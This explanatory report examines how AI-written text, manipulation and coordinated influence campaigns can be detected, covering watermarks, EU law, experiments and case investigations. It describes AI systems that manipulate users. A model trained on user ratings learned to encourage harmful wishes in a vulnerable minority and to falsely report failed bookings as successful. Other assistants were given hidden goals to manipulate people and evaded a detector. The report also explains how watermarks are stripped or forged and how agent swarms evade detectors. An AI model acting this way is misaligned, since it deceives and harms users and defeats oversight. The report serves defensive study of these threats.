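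This is consistent with the limit from Sadasivan and colleagues. If a detector makes almost no errors, TV for that kind of text must be close to 1, so the limit allows an AUROC close to 1. Today's chatbots write in a recognisable way. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions a fondness for the word "quietly" and for sentences that reject one description to offer another. Companies could reduce these habits, and an operator can train a model on the writing of the people it is meant to resemble.

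Messages that blend in may be less effective, however. In the Zurich study, the community-aligned comments came from a model trained on the forum's own writing, and they received about half as many deltas as the generic ones. This is only weak evidence, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly and the training was meant to match the community's style and norms, not to evade a detector. The illusory attacks also usually did less damage when they were better hidden.

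High average accuracy can also hide large differences between groups of writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average. Those detectors are now old, but a platform that moderates messages from around the world would still need to measure false positives separately for non-native speakers. Where AI text is rare, even a 0.5% false positive rate means that most flagged messages were written by people.

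### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that the AI company puts into the text so that detection doesn't depend on the model's writing habits. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a method simple enough to work through by hand. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, but this explanation uses whole words for simplicity.

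1. Before the model chooses a word, the software combines a secret key with the previous word. It uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. The software raises the chances of the green words slightly. If "overcast" and "grey" would both fit and only "grey" is green, the model becomes more likely to write "grey".
3. The lists change with every word, so a reader sees no pattern.
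4. To test a passage, someone who has the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green words.

Human writing should be about half green. For T words, of which G are green, the test calculates how far the count is from half, measured in standard deviations:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 130 of 200 words are green, z is 4.2. Only about three in 100,000 human texts would have a z above 4 by chance. In a 50-word passage with the same proportion of green words, z is only 2.1, which about 2% of human passages would reach by chance.

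Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally uses a random number to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". The watermarked version computes that number from a key and the preceding few words. Each word remains as likely as before, but someone with the key can check whether the choices in a passage match those the key would have produced. Anthropic reports no effect on quality in its internal tests.

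Both methods work only where the model could have chosen a different word. It has no real choice after "2 + 2 =" and few choices in computer code. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a paragraph in which only eight of the 55 words could easily have been replaced. At that rate, a 150-word message would have about 22 places for the mark.

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, is easier to detect in longer passages. At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's figures show that its detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics.

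### Rewriting, unmarked models and forged marks

When someone had changed a quarter of the words in a watermarked text, OpenAI's detector found the watermark only 17% of the time. A positive result is still useful, because it is 17 times as likely for a marked text as for an unmarked one. A negative result barely changes the odds that a text was marked, because the detector finds nothing in 83% of the edited AI passages and 99% of the unmarked ones.

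Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method appears to withstand editing much better in theory. In their example, all 1,000 tokens are green and an attacker changes 200. Each change can spoil two positions, because the next token's lists depend on the altered one. Even if they all do, 600 green tokens remain, giving a z of 6.3. But real text is shorter and has far fewer free choices, and a mark that depends on more of the preceding words is more fragile. If each choice depends on the previous four words, a position survives only when five words in a row are unchanged. With a quarter of the words replaced at random, 0.75⁵, or 24%, of positions survive.

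Many AI messages carry no watermark. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the operator controls the software that picks the words and can leave the watermark out. Coverage is uneven even among commercial models. Anthropic marks text from its new models worldwide. OpenAI began marking eligible ChatGPT text in the EU in October 2026. But business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, as someone building an agent normally would, get no watermark unless they switch it on.

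Each company has its own watermark key, so a platform would have to run a separate test for every provider. If ten tests each wrongly flag 1% of human passages, and their errors are independent, at least one test will flag about 9.6% of human passages. To keep the total at 1%, each test could wrongly flag only about 0.1%, and this stricter threshold would miss more AI text. OpenAI has so far limited its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because of the risk of missed marks and false positives.

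A genuine mark can also mislead. Suppose a model writes a careful article about vaccine safety and somebody inserts "not" into two sentences. The watermark survives the edit, and a test would connect the AI company with a false medical claim. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes a trade-off between marks that survive editing, which people can use to attribute altered text to a provider, and marks that nobody can forge, which are easy to remove. Puccetti found no method that met all the requirements in EU law.

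### Provenance records

The usual example of an unforgeable mark is a provenance record, signed information about where a file came from and how it was changed. Most companies use an open standard called C2PA. When a model makes an image, the company's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the image without updating the record, the image's fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

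The C2PA record is easy to lose because it is attached to the file rather than embedded in the picture. OpenAI notes that uploading, resizing or taking a screenshot can break or remove it. The company therefore gives its images both a C2PA record, which can hold details, and an invisible watermark, which is more likely to survive on a social network.

Records work poorly for the messages used in most social engineering because a sentence typed into a chat window has no file to hold a signature. Puccetti points out that combining records with watermarks does not solve the forgery problem for text either, because someone can delete the record and then alter the words while the watermark survives. A valid record is good evidence that a file came from its stated source, but a missing record is weak evidence of anything, since honest people lose records whenever they share screenshots.

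### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure and marking, and most of these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. AI systems already on the market before that date had a grace period to start marking their output, which ended on 2 December (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

| Duty | Who must do it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | The company that provides the system | Cases where this is obvious |
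| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | The company that provides the system | Help with standard editing |
| Label deepfakes | Whoever uses the system to make them | A lighter duty for evident art or satire |
| Label AI text published to inform people about matters of public interest | Whoever uses the system to publish it | Text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for |

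The disclosure duty covers agents as well as chatbots if their providers intend them to deal with people, according to European Commission guidance summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). In June, the Commission introduced a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to Anthropic, the code has about 190 signatories.

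The code sets a threshold of 200 tokens for text watermarks because marking very short texts can reduce their quality. A request for a passcode or a gift card may take 20 words, so much social engineering happens in messages below that threshold. Even at 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector missed about one in five watermarked psychology passages.

Fraudsters are unlikely to obey a labelling law, but it may still help indirectly. If ordinary companies comply, an agent's failure to identify itself will become stronger evidence of bad intent than it is now. Without having to prove that anyone was manipulated, a regulator could also act against a company that hides its use of AI.

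### When honest people write with AI too

Even a perfect detector of AI text would provide only weak evidence of manipulation if AI also wrote many honest messages. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI writes 90% of manipulative messages and 5% of honest ones. Learning that AI wrote a message then multiplies the odds that it is manipulative by 18. If AI instead writes 60% of honest messages, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5. If one message in 10,000 is manipulative overall, the chance that an AI-written message is manipulative is then about 1 in 6,700.

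Watermarks add to this problem because they record that an AI was involved, not whether it was the author. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers could add an AI signature to their own press releases by using Claude to tidy or translate them. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that the mark flags text the model has only proofread, while a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a label. Anthropic says, however, that light proofreading may change too few words for its test to detect. A translation is fully marked because Claude chooses every word. If an immigrant has Claude translate an honest letter to her landlord, the letter will test as AI.

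Knowing that an AI wrote a message is more informative when the sender claims to be a particular person or to have lived through something. If a Reddit user had known that software wrote the story about the statutory rape, the argument that relied on it would have failed. But a real survivor might ask Claude to rewrite a painful first draft before posting it. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, so the survivor's story and the invented one could produce the same result.

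## Telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion

Manipulation has no signature comparable to the writing habits or hidden watermarks that software can search for when detecting AI text. Whether a sentence manipulates someone depends on whether it is true, what the speaker wants and what the listener already knows, and most of that is missing from the text. In experiments so far, software has caught blunt manipulation more reliably than subtle manipulation.

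### What makes influence manipulative

Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three common accounts of manipulation: it bypasses reason, it tricks people, or it pressures them.

Defining manipulation as bypassing reason, or changing what people do without giving them anything to weigh, would include the photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, which works mostly through disgust but which few people would call manipulative. The trickery account says that a manipulator causes a mistake, such as a false belief or a misplaced fear. This covers a car dealer who invents a rival buyer, but not a colleague who nags until you give in, since he hides nothing. The pressure account covers the colleague but not the dealer, who may lie without applying any pressure.

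All three accounts were written with human manipulators in mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked how an AI system might manipulate people when its designers never meant it to. They proposed looking at incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the score it is trained to maximise. For example, if a video service trains its software to maximise viewing time, the software has an incentive to make viewers dependent. But having an incentive doesn't prove that the software acts on it. A language model can also learn manipulative habits without any incentive, by imitating characters in novels.

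Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One possible test is to change the situation so that a tactic stops working. If the system switches to another tactic that has the same influence on the person, the influence was probably intentional. Carroll and colleagues add that calling this "intent" does not relieve the designers of responsibility.

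Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can't measure it simply by asking people, because the question may lead them to say they noticed something.

Harm means the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence. Measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise and a judgement about which changes are bad. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors because most people never change the setting. Some would call that beneficial manipulation, and others would say it harms people by bypassing their judgement.

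Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point to guilt trips as a problem for tying manipulation closely to covertness. A mother who says "after all I've done for you" isn't hiding anything from her son, and she isn't coercing him, because he can still refuse. Guilt trips are a good reason to count open pressure as manipulation, so a detector of hidden influence would miss some cases.

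### Three hard cases

Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop you boarding a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real. Fact-checking wouldn't catch this, because the speaker misleads you by leaving out the flights that landed safely. But selecting facts can't be enough to make a message manipulative, since lawyers, advertisers and friends with strong opinions all do it, and their listeners expect it. Selection is worse when the speaker poses as a neutral adviser. To detect such manipulation, a system would have to identify which facts are missing and what role the speaker has claimed.

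Suppose a friendly bot chats with a widower every evening for six weeks, mostly about football and his garden, and then asks for $2,000 to pay a hospital bill. Every message before the request could have come from a real friend, so a detector that reacted to warmth alone would also flag many friendships. If the bot has claimed to be a woman in Leeds, it has used a false identity from the first day, but nothing in the chat reveals that. The request is the first suspicious sign, but real friends sometimes ask for loans too, and by then he is attached to her.

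The third case is flattery that no one designed. A man asks a chatbot about his plan to open another restaurant, and it calls the plan brilliant. The company trained the model on users' ratings, and users tend to rate praise highly. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition from the philosopher Daniel Susser and others that requires manipulation to be intentional, so the chatbot's praise may not qualify. Another philosopher, Marcia Baron, requires only that the manipulator pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. That could cover a company that knew training on ratings was making its model flatter users and continued anyway.

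Judging whether the crash stories are manipulative requires knowing the facts. Judging the friendly bot requires knowing the operator's plan, and judging the flattery requires knowing how the company trained the model.

### Why a single message is weak evidence

"The price goes up on Friday, so decide soon" is useful advice if the price really goes up on Friday, and a manipulative lie if it doesn't. "Don't tell your sister yet" might come from someone planning a surprise party or from a fraudster isolating a victim. The honest and manipulative versions are worded identically, so telling them apart requires knowing the facts, the history of the relationship or the speaker's aim.

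Some phrases are more common in manipulation, so a message's wording can still be evidence of it. Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge check Gemini 3 Pro's conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and invented urgency. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

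Replies were about 3.4 times as likely to contain a cue when the model had instructions to manipulate. A cue is still weak evidence of such instructions if few models have them, and about seven in ten of the manipulating model's replies contained no cue.

A whole conversation is more informative than a single reply. If cues occurred independently across replies, a five-reply conversation would have two or more replies with cues 48% of the time with the instruction and 6% without it, a ratio of about 7. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a model that has appealed to fear once may do so again with the same person.

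### Recognising a malicious assistant

In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) tested whether software could pick out malicious assistants from whole conversations. Their simulated users were language models with short invented personalities. Each user asked an AI assistant for help with a decision in one of eight areas, from what to have for lunch to whether to report wrongdoing at work. The researchers instructed about four in five assistants to help and the rest to lead the user to a decision that contradicted the user's own goals.

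One malicious assistant advised a user who wanted to report unethical behaviour. It first praised him by comparing him to his father, then described how reporting could leave him in a dead-end job or out of work. Finally, it reassured him that a quieter approach would protect his career and keep his dog fed.

The detector was also a language model. It first summarised what each speaker seemed to be trying to achieve, then used these summaries and the conversation to judge whether there was manipulation. Pi and colleagues asked it for a yes or no, and then for a score from 0 to 10 with a cut-off at 2. The totals below combine their results from all eight areas. The last row applies the same error rates to a setting in which one assistant in 1,000 is malicious.

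| | Yes or no | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious assistants caught | 395 of 1,472 (27%) | 1,177 of 1,472 (80%) |
| Honest assistants wrongly flagged | 15 of 6,520 (0.2%) | 129 of 6,520 (2.0%) |
| Share of alarms that were right in the test | 96% | 90% |
| Share that would be right at 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 4% |

Scoring assistants instead of asking a yes-or-no question reduced the share of malicious assistants missed from 73% to 20%, but produced almost nine times as many false alarms. That tradeoff was worthwhile in the experiment, where nearly one in five assistants was malicious. But a company screening mostly honest assistants would get about 25 alarms for each malicious one it caught, compared with about ten using the yes-or-no question.

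Results also varied by subject. The yes-or-no detector caught 52% of malicious assistants in conversations about money, but no more than 33% in any other area. Pi and colleagues suggest that financial manipulation has clearer signs, such as misleading claims about investments. The scoring detector raised 60 of its 129 false alarms in conversations about reporting wrongdoing. One likely reason is that an honest adviser would also mention the risk of retaliation, so the honest and malicious assistants said similar things.

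Assistants that planned their approach were harder to detect and more successful. With a single recommendation, simulated users accepted the advice of 15% of the planners and 2% of the others. When the assistants could respond to the user's reaction and try again, these figures rose to 36% and 6%. Yet the planners received lower manipulation scores in every area. They often began by agreeing with the user, then emphasised the risks of the user's choice and gradually introduced an alternative. Assistants that contradicted the user from the start were easier to recognise and refuse.

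These figures come from a small hackathon project, and real people may resist different things from simulated ones. Pi and colleagues chose the cut-off of 2 because it worked best, so the 80% may be too high for new conversations. The malicious assistants were also easy to label because they had explicit orders to do harm, unlike the chatbot that praised the restaurant plan.

### When a model manipulates only a few people

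Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of flattery in an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, without ever telling it to manipulate anyone.

In one setting, the model played a therapist. Most users rated sound advice more highly, but a small group gave better ratings when the model encouraged a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. Even when this group was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions usually hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the effect persisted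 when the researchers removed that hint.

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained model standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. It scored no differently from the original model.

The standard tests missed the behaviour because their questions didn't come from users like the susceptible ones. The rarity of those users doesn't fully explain the miss, since a random sample of 100 of the therapy conversations would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. An auditor would have to test the model on the kinds of conversation it was trained on, and Williams and colleagues point out that normally only the developer has those. Even with such conversations, an AI judge recognised open encouragement of drug use or violence much better than subtle steering.

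Attempts to train the manipulation away sometimes made it harder to see. In another setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying but began to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the model's test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

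The experiment shows that manipulation can develop without anyone ordering it, and that a model can score well on average and still seriously harm a few people. It can't show how often this happens in commercial products, because the models were small by today's standards and the users were simulated, some of them designed to reward bad advice.

### How laboratories test for manipulation

Testing whether a model changes real people's minds requires human participants. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants first recorded an opinion or preference. Some then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which was given a hidden goal and sometimes told to manipulate them. Others read cards with arguments for one side. Afterwards the researchers measured whether participants' opinions had changed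 and whether they would act on those opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

In public policy, both versions of the chatbot influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures. The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues but did not significantly change the results. The version told to manipulate would therefore look much more dangerous than the other if judged by its cues rather than its effects.

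Some cues may have been counterproductive. Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, which were among the most common cues. They were more likely to move when the chatbot disparaged other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may also have used appeals to fear when someone was already resisting.

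The effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health, where one version of the chatbot did worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company therefore can't assume that a model with little influence on British voters would also have little on Indian investors.

The studies measured how far the chatbot influenced people, whether by fair or manipulative means, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy". The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting facts, which is how the crash stories mislead. The conversations could be as short as five exchanges, which is too short to test a bot that spends six weeks building trust.

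Companies use tests like these to decide whether a model is safe to release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets what it calls an exploratory threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm on a severe scale. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability to be assessed, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

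Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes an early version of the public policy study. In this version, which had 610 participants, Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative cues than its predecessor but was not significantly more effective, and Google concluded that it had not reached the threshold. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers.

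A model can stay below Google's threshold and still be able to talk one person out of her savings, because the threshold concerns severe, large-scale harm. A low rate of overtly harmful answers is also weak evidence that the friendly bot is safe, because each of its messages is harmless on its own.

### What Article 5 of the AI Act requires

Laws against manipulation have to distinguish it from persuasion despite these difficulties. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. To enforce it, a regulator has to establish four things.

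| What the regulator must show | Why it can be difficult |
|---|---|
| The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Single messages may look innocent, and nobody may have chosen the technique |
| The aim or effect was to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | This requires evidence of what people knew and understood at the time |
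| As a result, they made a decision that they would not otherwise have made | Nobody can observe the decision they would have made |
| The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to | Many losses are small, delayed or emotional |

The false friend in Leeds would be a fairly strong case. The identity was false, the widower would almost certainly not have paid a stranger's hospital bill, and $2,000 may be a significant loss for him. But the operator is also committing fraud, which was illegal long before the AI Act. The article matters more for lawful businesses, whose cases are harder.

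"Purposefully" is the most disputed word. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, writing about a draft of the Act, connect it to intent, which would exclude a system that manipulates people only incidentally. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for the intent behind an AI system in its designers' aims, the product's purpose and the user's intention, among other places. It also considers foreseeable effects, which would make the test more like negligence. Under that test, a company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings would find it hard to claim that it couldn't have foreseen flattery, because researchers have warned about it for years.

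The Act makes some of this easier because it covers techniques whose effect is to distort behaviour, even if that was not their objective. Its introductory recitals also say that the company need not have intended significant harm. Other laws differ on whether intent is required. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the US but not in the UK. US law on deceptive trading mostly doesn't require intent, although courts still treat it as key evidence.

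Personalisation makes it difficult to show that people could not make an informed decision. Courts often ask whether a message would mislead a reasonable person, but a chatbot can adapt its message to one unusually trusting user. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies may generate so many versions of an advertisement that they can't monitor or recover them all. A regulator investigating the therapist model would need the conversations with the susceptible 2% of users, because conversations with the other 98% would support the defence.

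### Measuring harm instead of covertness

One could object that this attention to hidden methods is unnecessary. If people who use a chatbot end up poorer or sicker than similar people who don't, a regulator could act on that without proving that anyone was deceived. Akbulut and colleagues' studies suggest a method, which is to assign people at random to the chatbot or to something else and compare what they do. This approach would also cover guilt trips and unplanned flattery, which definitions based on covertness or intent can miss.

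Harm to an individual can rarely be traced to one conversation. Suppose 1,000 people discuss their savings with a chatbot and 300 of them move the money into a risky fund, compared with 200 out of 1,000 who read a neutral leaflet. If the chatbot put nobody off the fund, it caused 100 of the 300 moves. The chance that it caused any one investor's move is therefore only one in three. That falls short of the "more likely than not" standard in many civil courts, even though the effect on the group is clear.

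Small harms are even harder to trace. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of people who stay on a platform longer than they want to. Losing one evening may mean only that some laundry goes undone, but losing years of evenings is a serious harm that no single session caused. The AI Act's recitals mention harm that accumulates over time, but someone still has to measure it and separate it from changes in people's habits that have other causes.

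This is a bigger obstacle for a victim seeking compensation than for a regulator. The Act covers harm to groups and harm that is reasonably likely, so a regulator could cite the 100 extra moves as evidence without identifying the people who made them.

Even so, the comparison would not show that the chatbot manipulated anyone. An honest adviser might also persuade 100 more people to buy the fund by accurately explaining that it had higher expected returns, and those people would lose just as much if the market fell. To tell the two apart, the regulator would have to check whether the chatbot's claims were true, what it left out, what it was instructed to do, and what its training had rewarded.

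## Finding coordination across many accounts

In coordinated inauthentic behaviour, one operator runs many accounts that pose as independent people. This deceives readers even if every post is true, because they take a hundred opinions more seriously than one. Showing that the accounts share an operator is sometimes easier than judging whether a single message is manipulative, which can require facts about its truth, its purpose and the person reading it.

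### From content to behaviour

Early detectors looked for copied text or judged accounts one at a time. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, describe how researchers began comparing accounts with each other once operators mixed automated accounts with human ones. Assenmacher, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Real-Time and Unsupervised Campaign Detection in Social Media*, argued that finding a campaign is far more meaningful than analysing a single account but takes much more computing.

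Suppose 100 accounts praise a planned copper mine, each in its own words. No single post looks odd, but the accounts were all opened in the same fortnight, link to the same three websites, and log in through the same server. These traces come from how the operator runs the accounts, so better writing doesn't remove them.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend studying behaviour partly because a platform can then act against false identities without deciding which political claims are correct.

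### A coordination detector, step by step

Detectors differ in detail, but a typical one works like this:

1. Choose the traces to compare, such as posting times, links, wording, hosting or account creation dates.
2. Score how similar each pair of accounts is, allowing for how much each one posts.
3. Build a network by drawing a line between any two accounts that are similar enough.
4. Find clusters, which are groups with many lines among themselves and few to anyone else.
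5. Set the thresholds so that independent accounts would rarely reach them by chance.

The allowance for volume matters because busy accounts have more opportunities to match. In their first tests, Antonakaki and Ioannidis simply counted matching posts, and large news channels came out as more suspicious than the fake ones. They then used the score

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts by the two accounts. Two news channels with 3,000 posts each and 150 matches score 0.05. Two small accounts with 100 posts each and 30 matches score 0.3.

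The network can also connect posts instead of accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* converted each tweet into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It linked tweets with a similarity of at least 0.9 (identical tweets score 1), then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the network into clusters. Among tweets with the hashtag #StopTheSteal, this method identified 14,213 as parts of campaigns that repeated similar messages. Counting only campaigns of at least five posts reduced that number by 84%, to 2,276.

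Choosing a threshold requires an estimate of how often independent accounts would act together by chance. Suppose that two accounts each post 20 times a day, and that a detector counts how often both post in the same two-minute slot. If they post at random times around the clock, they will share about 17 slots in 30 days, and 60 would be very strong evidence of coordination. If both post only during the same eight hours, however, they will share about 50 by chance, and roughly one such pair in 14 will reach 60. An analyst who ignores daily activity patterns could therefore mistake two unrelated people in the same time zone for a coordinated pair.

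Comparing more accounts also produces more false lines. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so if one innocent pair in 10,000 crosses the threshold, the network will contain about 50 false lines. Clusters are better evidence, because false lines that occur independently would almost never connect three accounts to one another. But false lines often have a shared cause, as when three sports reporters at the same match all post about the same goal within two minutes.

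### The network of invented newsrooms

Anthropic combined several kinds of trace in its investigation of GTG-54002, a network it linked to a French advertising agency. About 70 websites posed as independent local newsrooms. Each had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the articles and shared them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of fictitious journalists.

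The agency used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite real ones. It slanted the same source story in opposite political directions for different audiences, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Every request specified the same machine-readable layout, exact character limits, and three or four links to other articles on the site. The links and layout were meant to raise the sites' search rankings.

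The operator registered the websites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the commenting accounts were opened that June and July. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for readers in different regions. A single software installation served all the sites on shared infrastructure, which let Anthropic connect them to one operator account.

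The three-minute gap would mean little on its own. If 70 independent sites each covered a story once, at a random time during the same day, about ten of the 2,415 pairs would publish within three minutes of each other. The near-identical text makes the timing much more informative, but the combination could still be innocent, since newspapers often print the same news agency report as soon as it arrives.

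A legitimate newspaper chain might also run 70 local titles from one office on shared hosting, launch them in the same summer and publish the same article in all of them. But it would openly name its owner and employ the reporters whose names it prints. In GTG-54002, the shared deployment showed that the sites were connected, but the evidence that their apparent independence was false came from the invented journalists.

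### What the provider saw and what the platforms saw

No observer of GTG-54002 had all the evidence:

| Evidence | Anthropic | X | Outside investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to rewrite one story for opposing audiences | Yes | No | No |
| Published articles, domain records and hosting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Login records of the commenting accounts | No | Yes | No |
| Agreements between the agency and its customers | No | No | No |

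The requests were especially useful because Anthropic could see one customer asking for posts on both sides of an argument. Two accounts that argue opposite sides look like opponents on X, so a platform that searched for accounts with the same opinions could have missed the connection.

Anthropic could not directly observe what happened to the articles after they left Claude, so it relied on public sources, other companies' data and published reporting. It found little engagement from real readers and put the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

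In another case, an operator used Claude to build dashboards for running about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. Anthropic could therefore see the control system, which X could not. But the dashboards' view and like counts came from the operator's own tools, and Anthropic could not verify them.

Providers also have to link accounts on their own services. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. His program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. A provider that examined each account separately would see a small customer, but the repeated batches could reveal that the accounts were connected.

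Platforms usually notice an operation later, but have better evidence about its accounts. The Record reported on an Iranian network that began on X in 2024 and expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Meta found it late that year through coordinated behaviour and links to earlier Iranian operations, and removed about 300 accounts and pages. Meta couldn't have used its own login records to find the network while it was active only on X.

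Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing evidence. Anthropic gave other companies the deployment identifier and a list of the GTG-54002 sites and accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar practice of publishing technical indicators for outside researchers. A platform can use a domain name from a provider's investigation to find every account that posted it.

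### Adding up scores for AI-written messages

The detectors described so far can be used without knowing whether an AI wrote the posts. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) tested detectors specifically on AI text, adding messages written by GPT to real social media streams. Grimme knew which messages had been added and could check each detector's results against them. A detector based on RoBERTa, an open language model from 2019, performed best.

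Grimme then combined the results for individual messages by user, time period and topic. One AI-written post about a polling station means little, but several accounts posting AI-written messages about it on the same afternoon could be a small campaign. The method recovered clear patterns in synthetic campaigns. Grimme also applied it to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, time periods and emerging topics.

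The detector's error rate is much harder to measure on the election data than on the synthetic campaigns, because nobody has a complete list of which posts AI wrote. Adding up many weak signals helps only if the detector's mistakes are fairly independent. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of human posts. Among 200 human posts on one topic, it should flag about ten, so 30 flags would look like a campaign. But if all 200 posts come from press officers, whose formal style the detector mistakes for AI 15% of the time, it should flag about 30 even though people wrote them all.

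A rise in AI-generated posts could also mean that more ordinary voters were using chatbots, so Grimme's evidence of coordination is more relevant to manipulation than the amount of AI text. The method would also have trouble with campaigns in which people write the posts and software only runs the accounts.

### How agents weaken the traces

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI swarms can avoid the similarities that older detectors rely on by giving each agent its own photograph, slang and posting rhythm. Dividing the work among many accounts also makes each one less conspicuous. Hammond and colleagues' concern about many subtle contacts from seemingly independent agents fits this pattern, because each contact needs to have only a small effect.

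*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* counts a group of agents as a swarm only if it adapts to feedback and has some autonomy. GTG-54002 does not clearly qualify, because Anthropic described a fixed system for producing articles rather than agents that changed tactics in response to readers. In the most advanced kind of swarm, agents would also revise intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves. An account that shared links in May might be befriending journalists in June, so a detector trained on its earlier behaviour could lose track of it.

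Older campaigns were easier to find partly because someone paid to run 20 accounts has little reason to invent 20 distinct personalities. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns that posed as grassroots movements and found very similar patterns across countries and periods, which it attributes partly to the workers' lack of personal commitment. An AI model can produce distinct personalities at almost no extra cost, so this explanation applies much less to AI-run campaigns. The study's other explanation, that any information campaign has to coordinate its message, still applies.

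Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how much of this coordination remains visible by adding fake channels to real data from Telegram, a messaging service with public broadcast channels. This way, they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign. Researchers often train detectors on operations that platforms have already caught. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, for example, used Twitter's list of accounts in state-linked operations. Researchers can't use such a list to measure how well a detector finds operations that Twitter missed.

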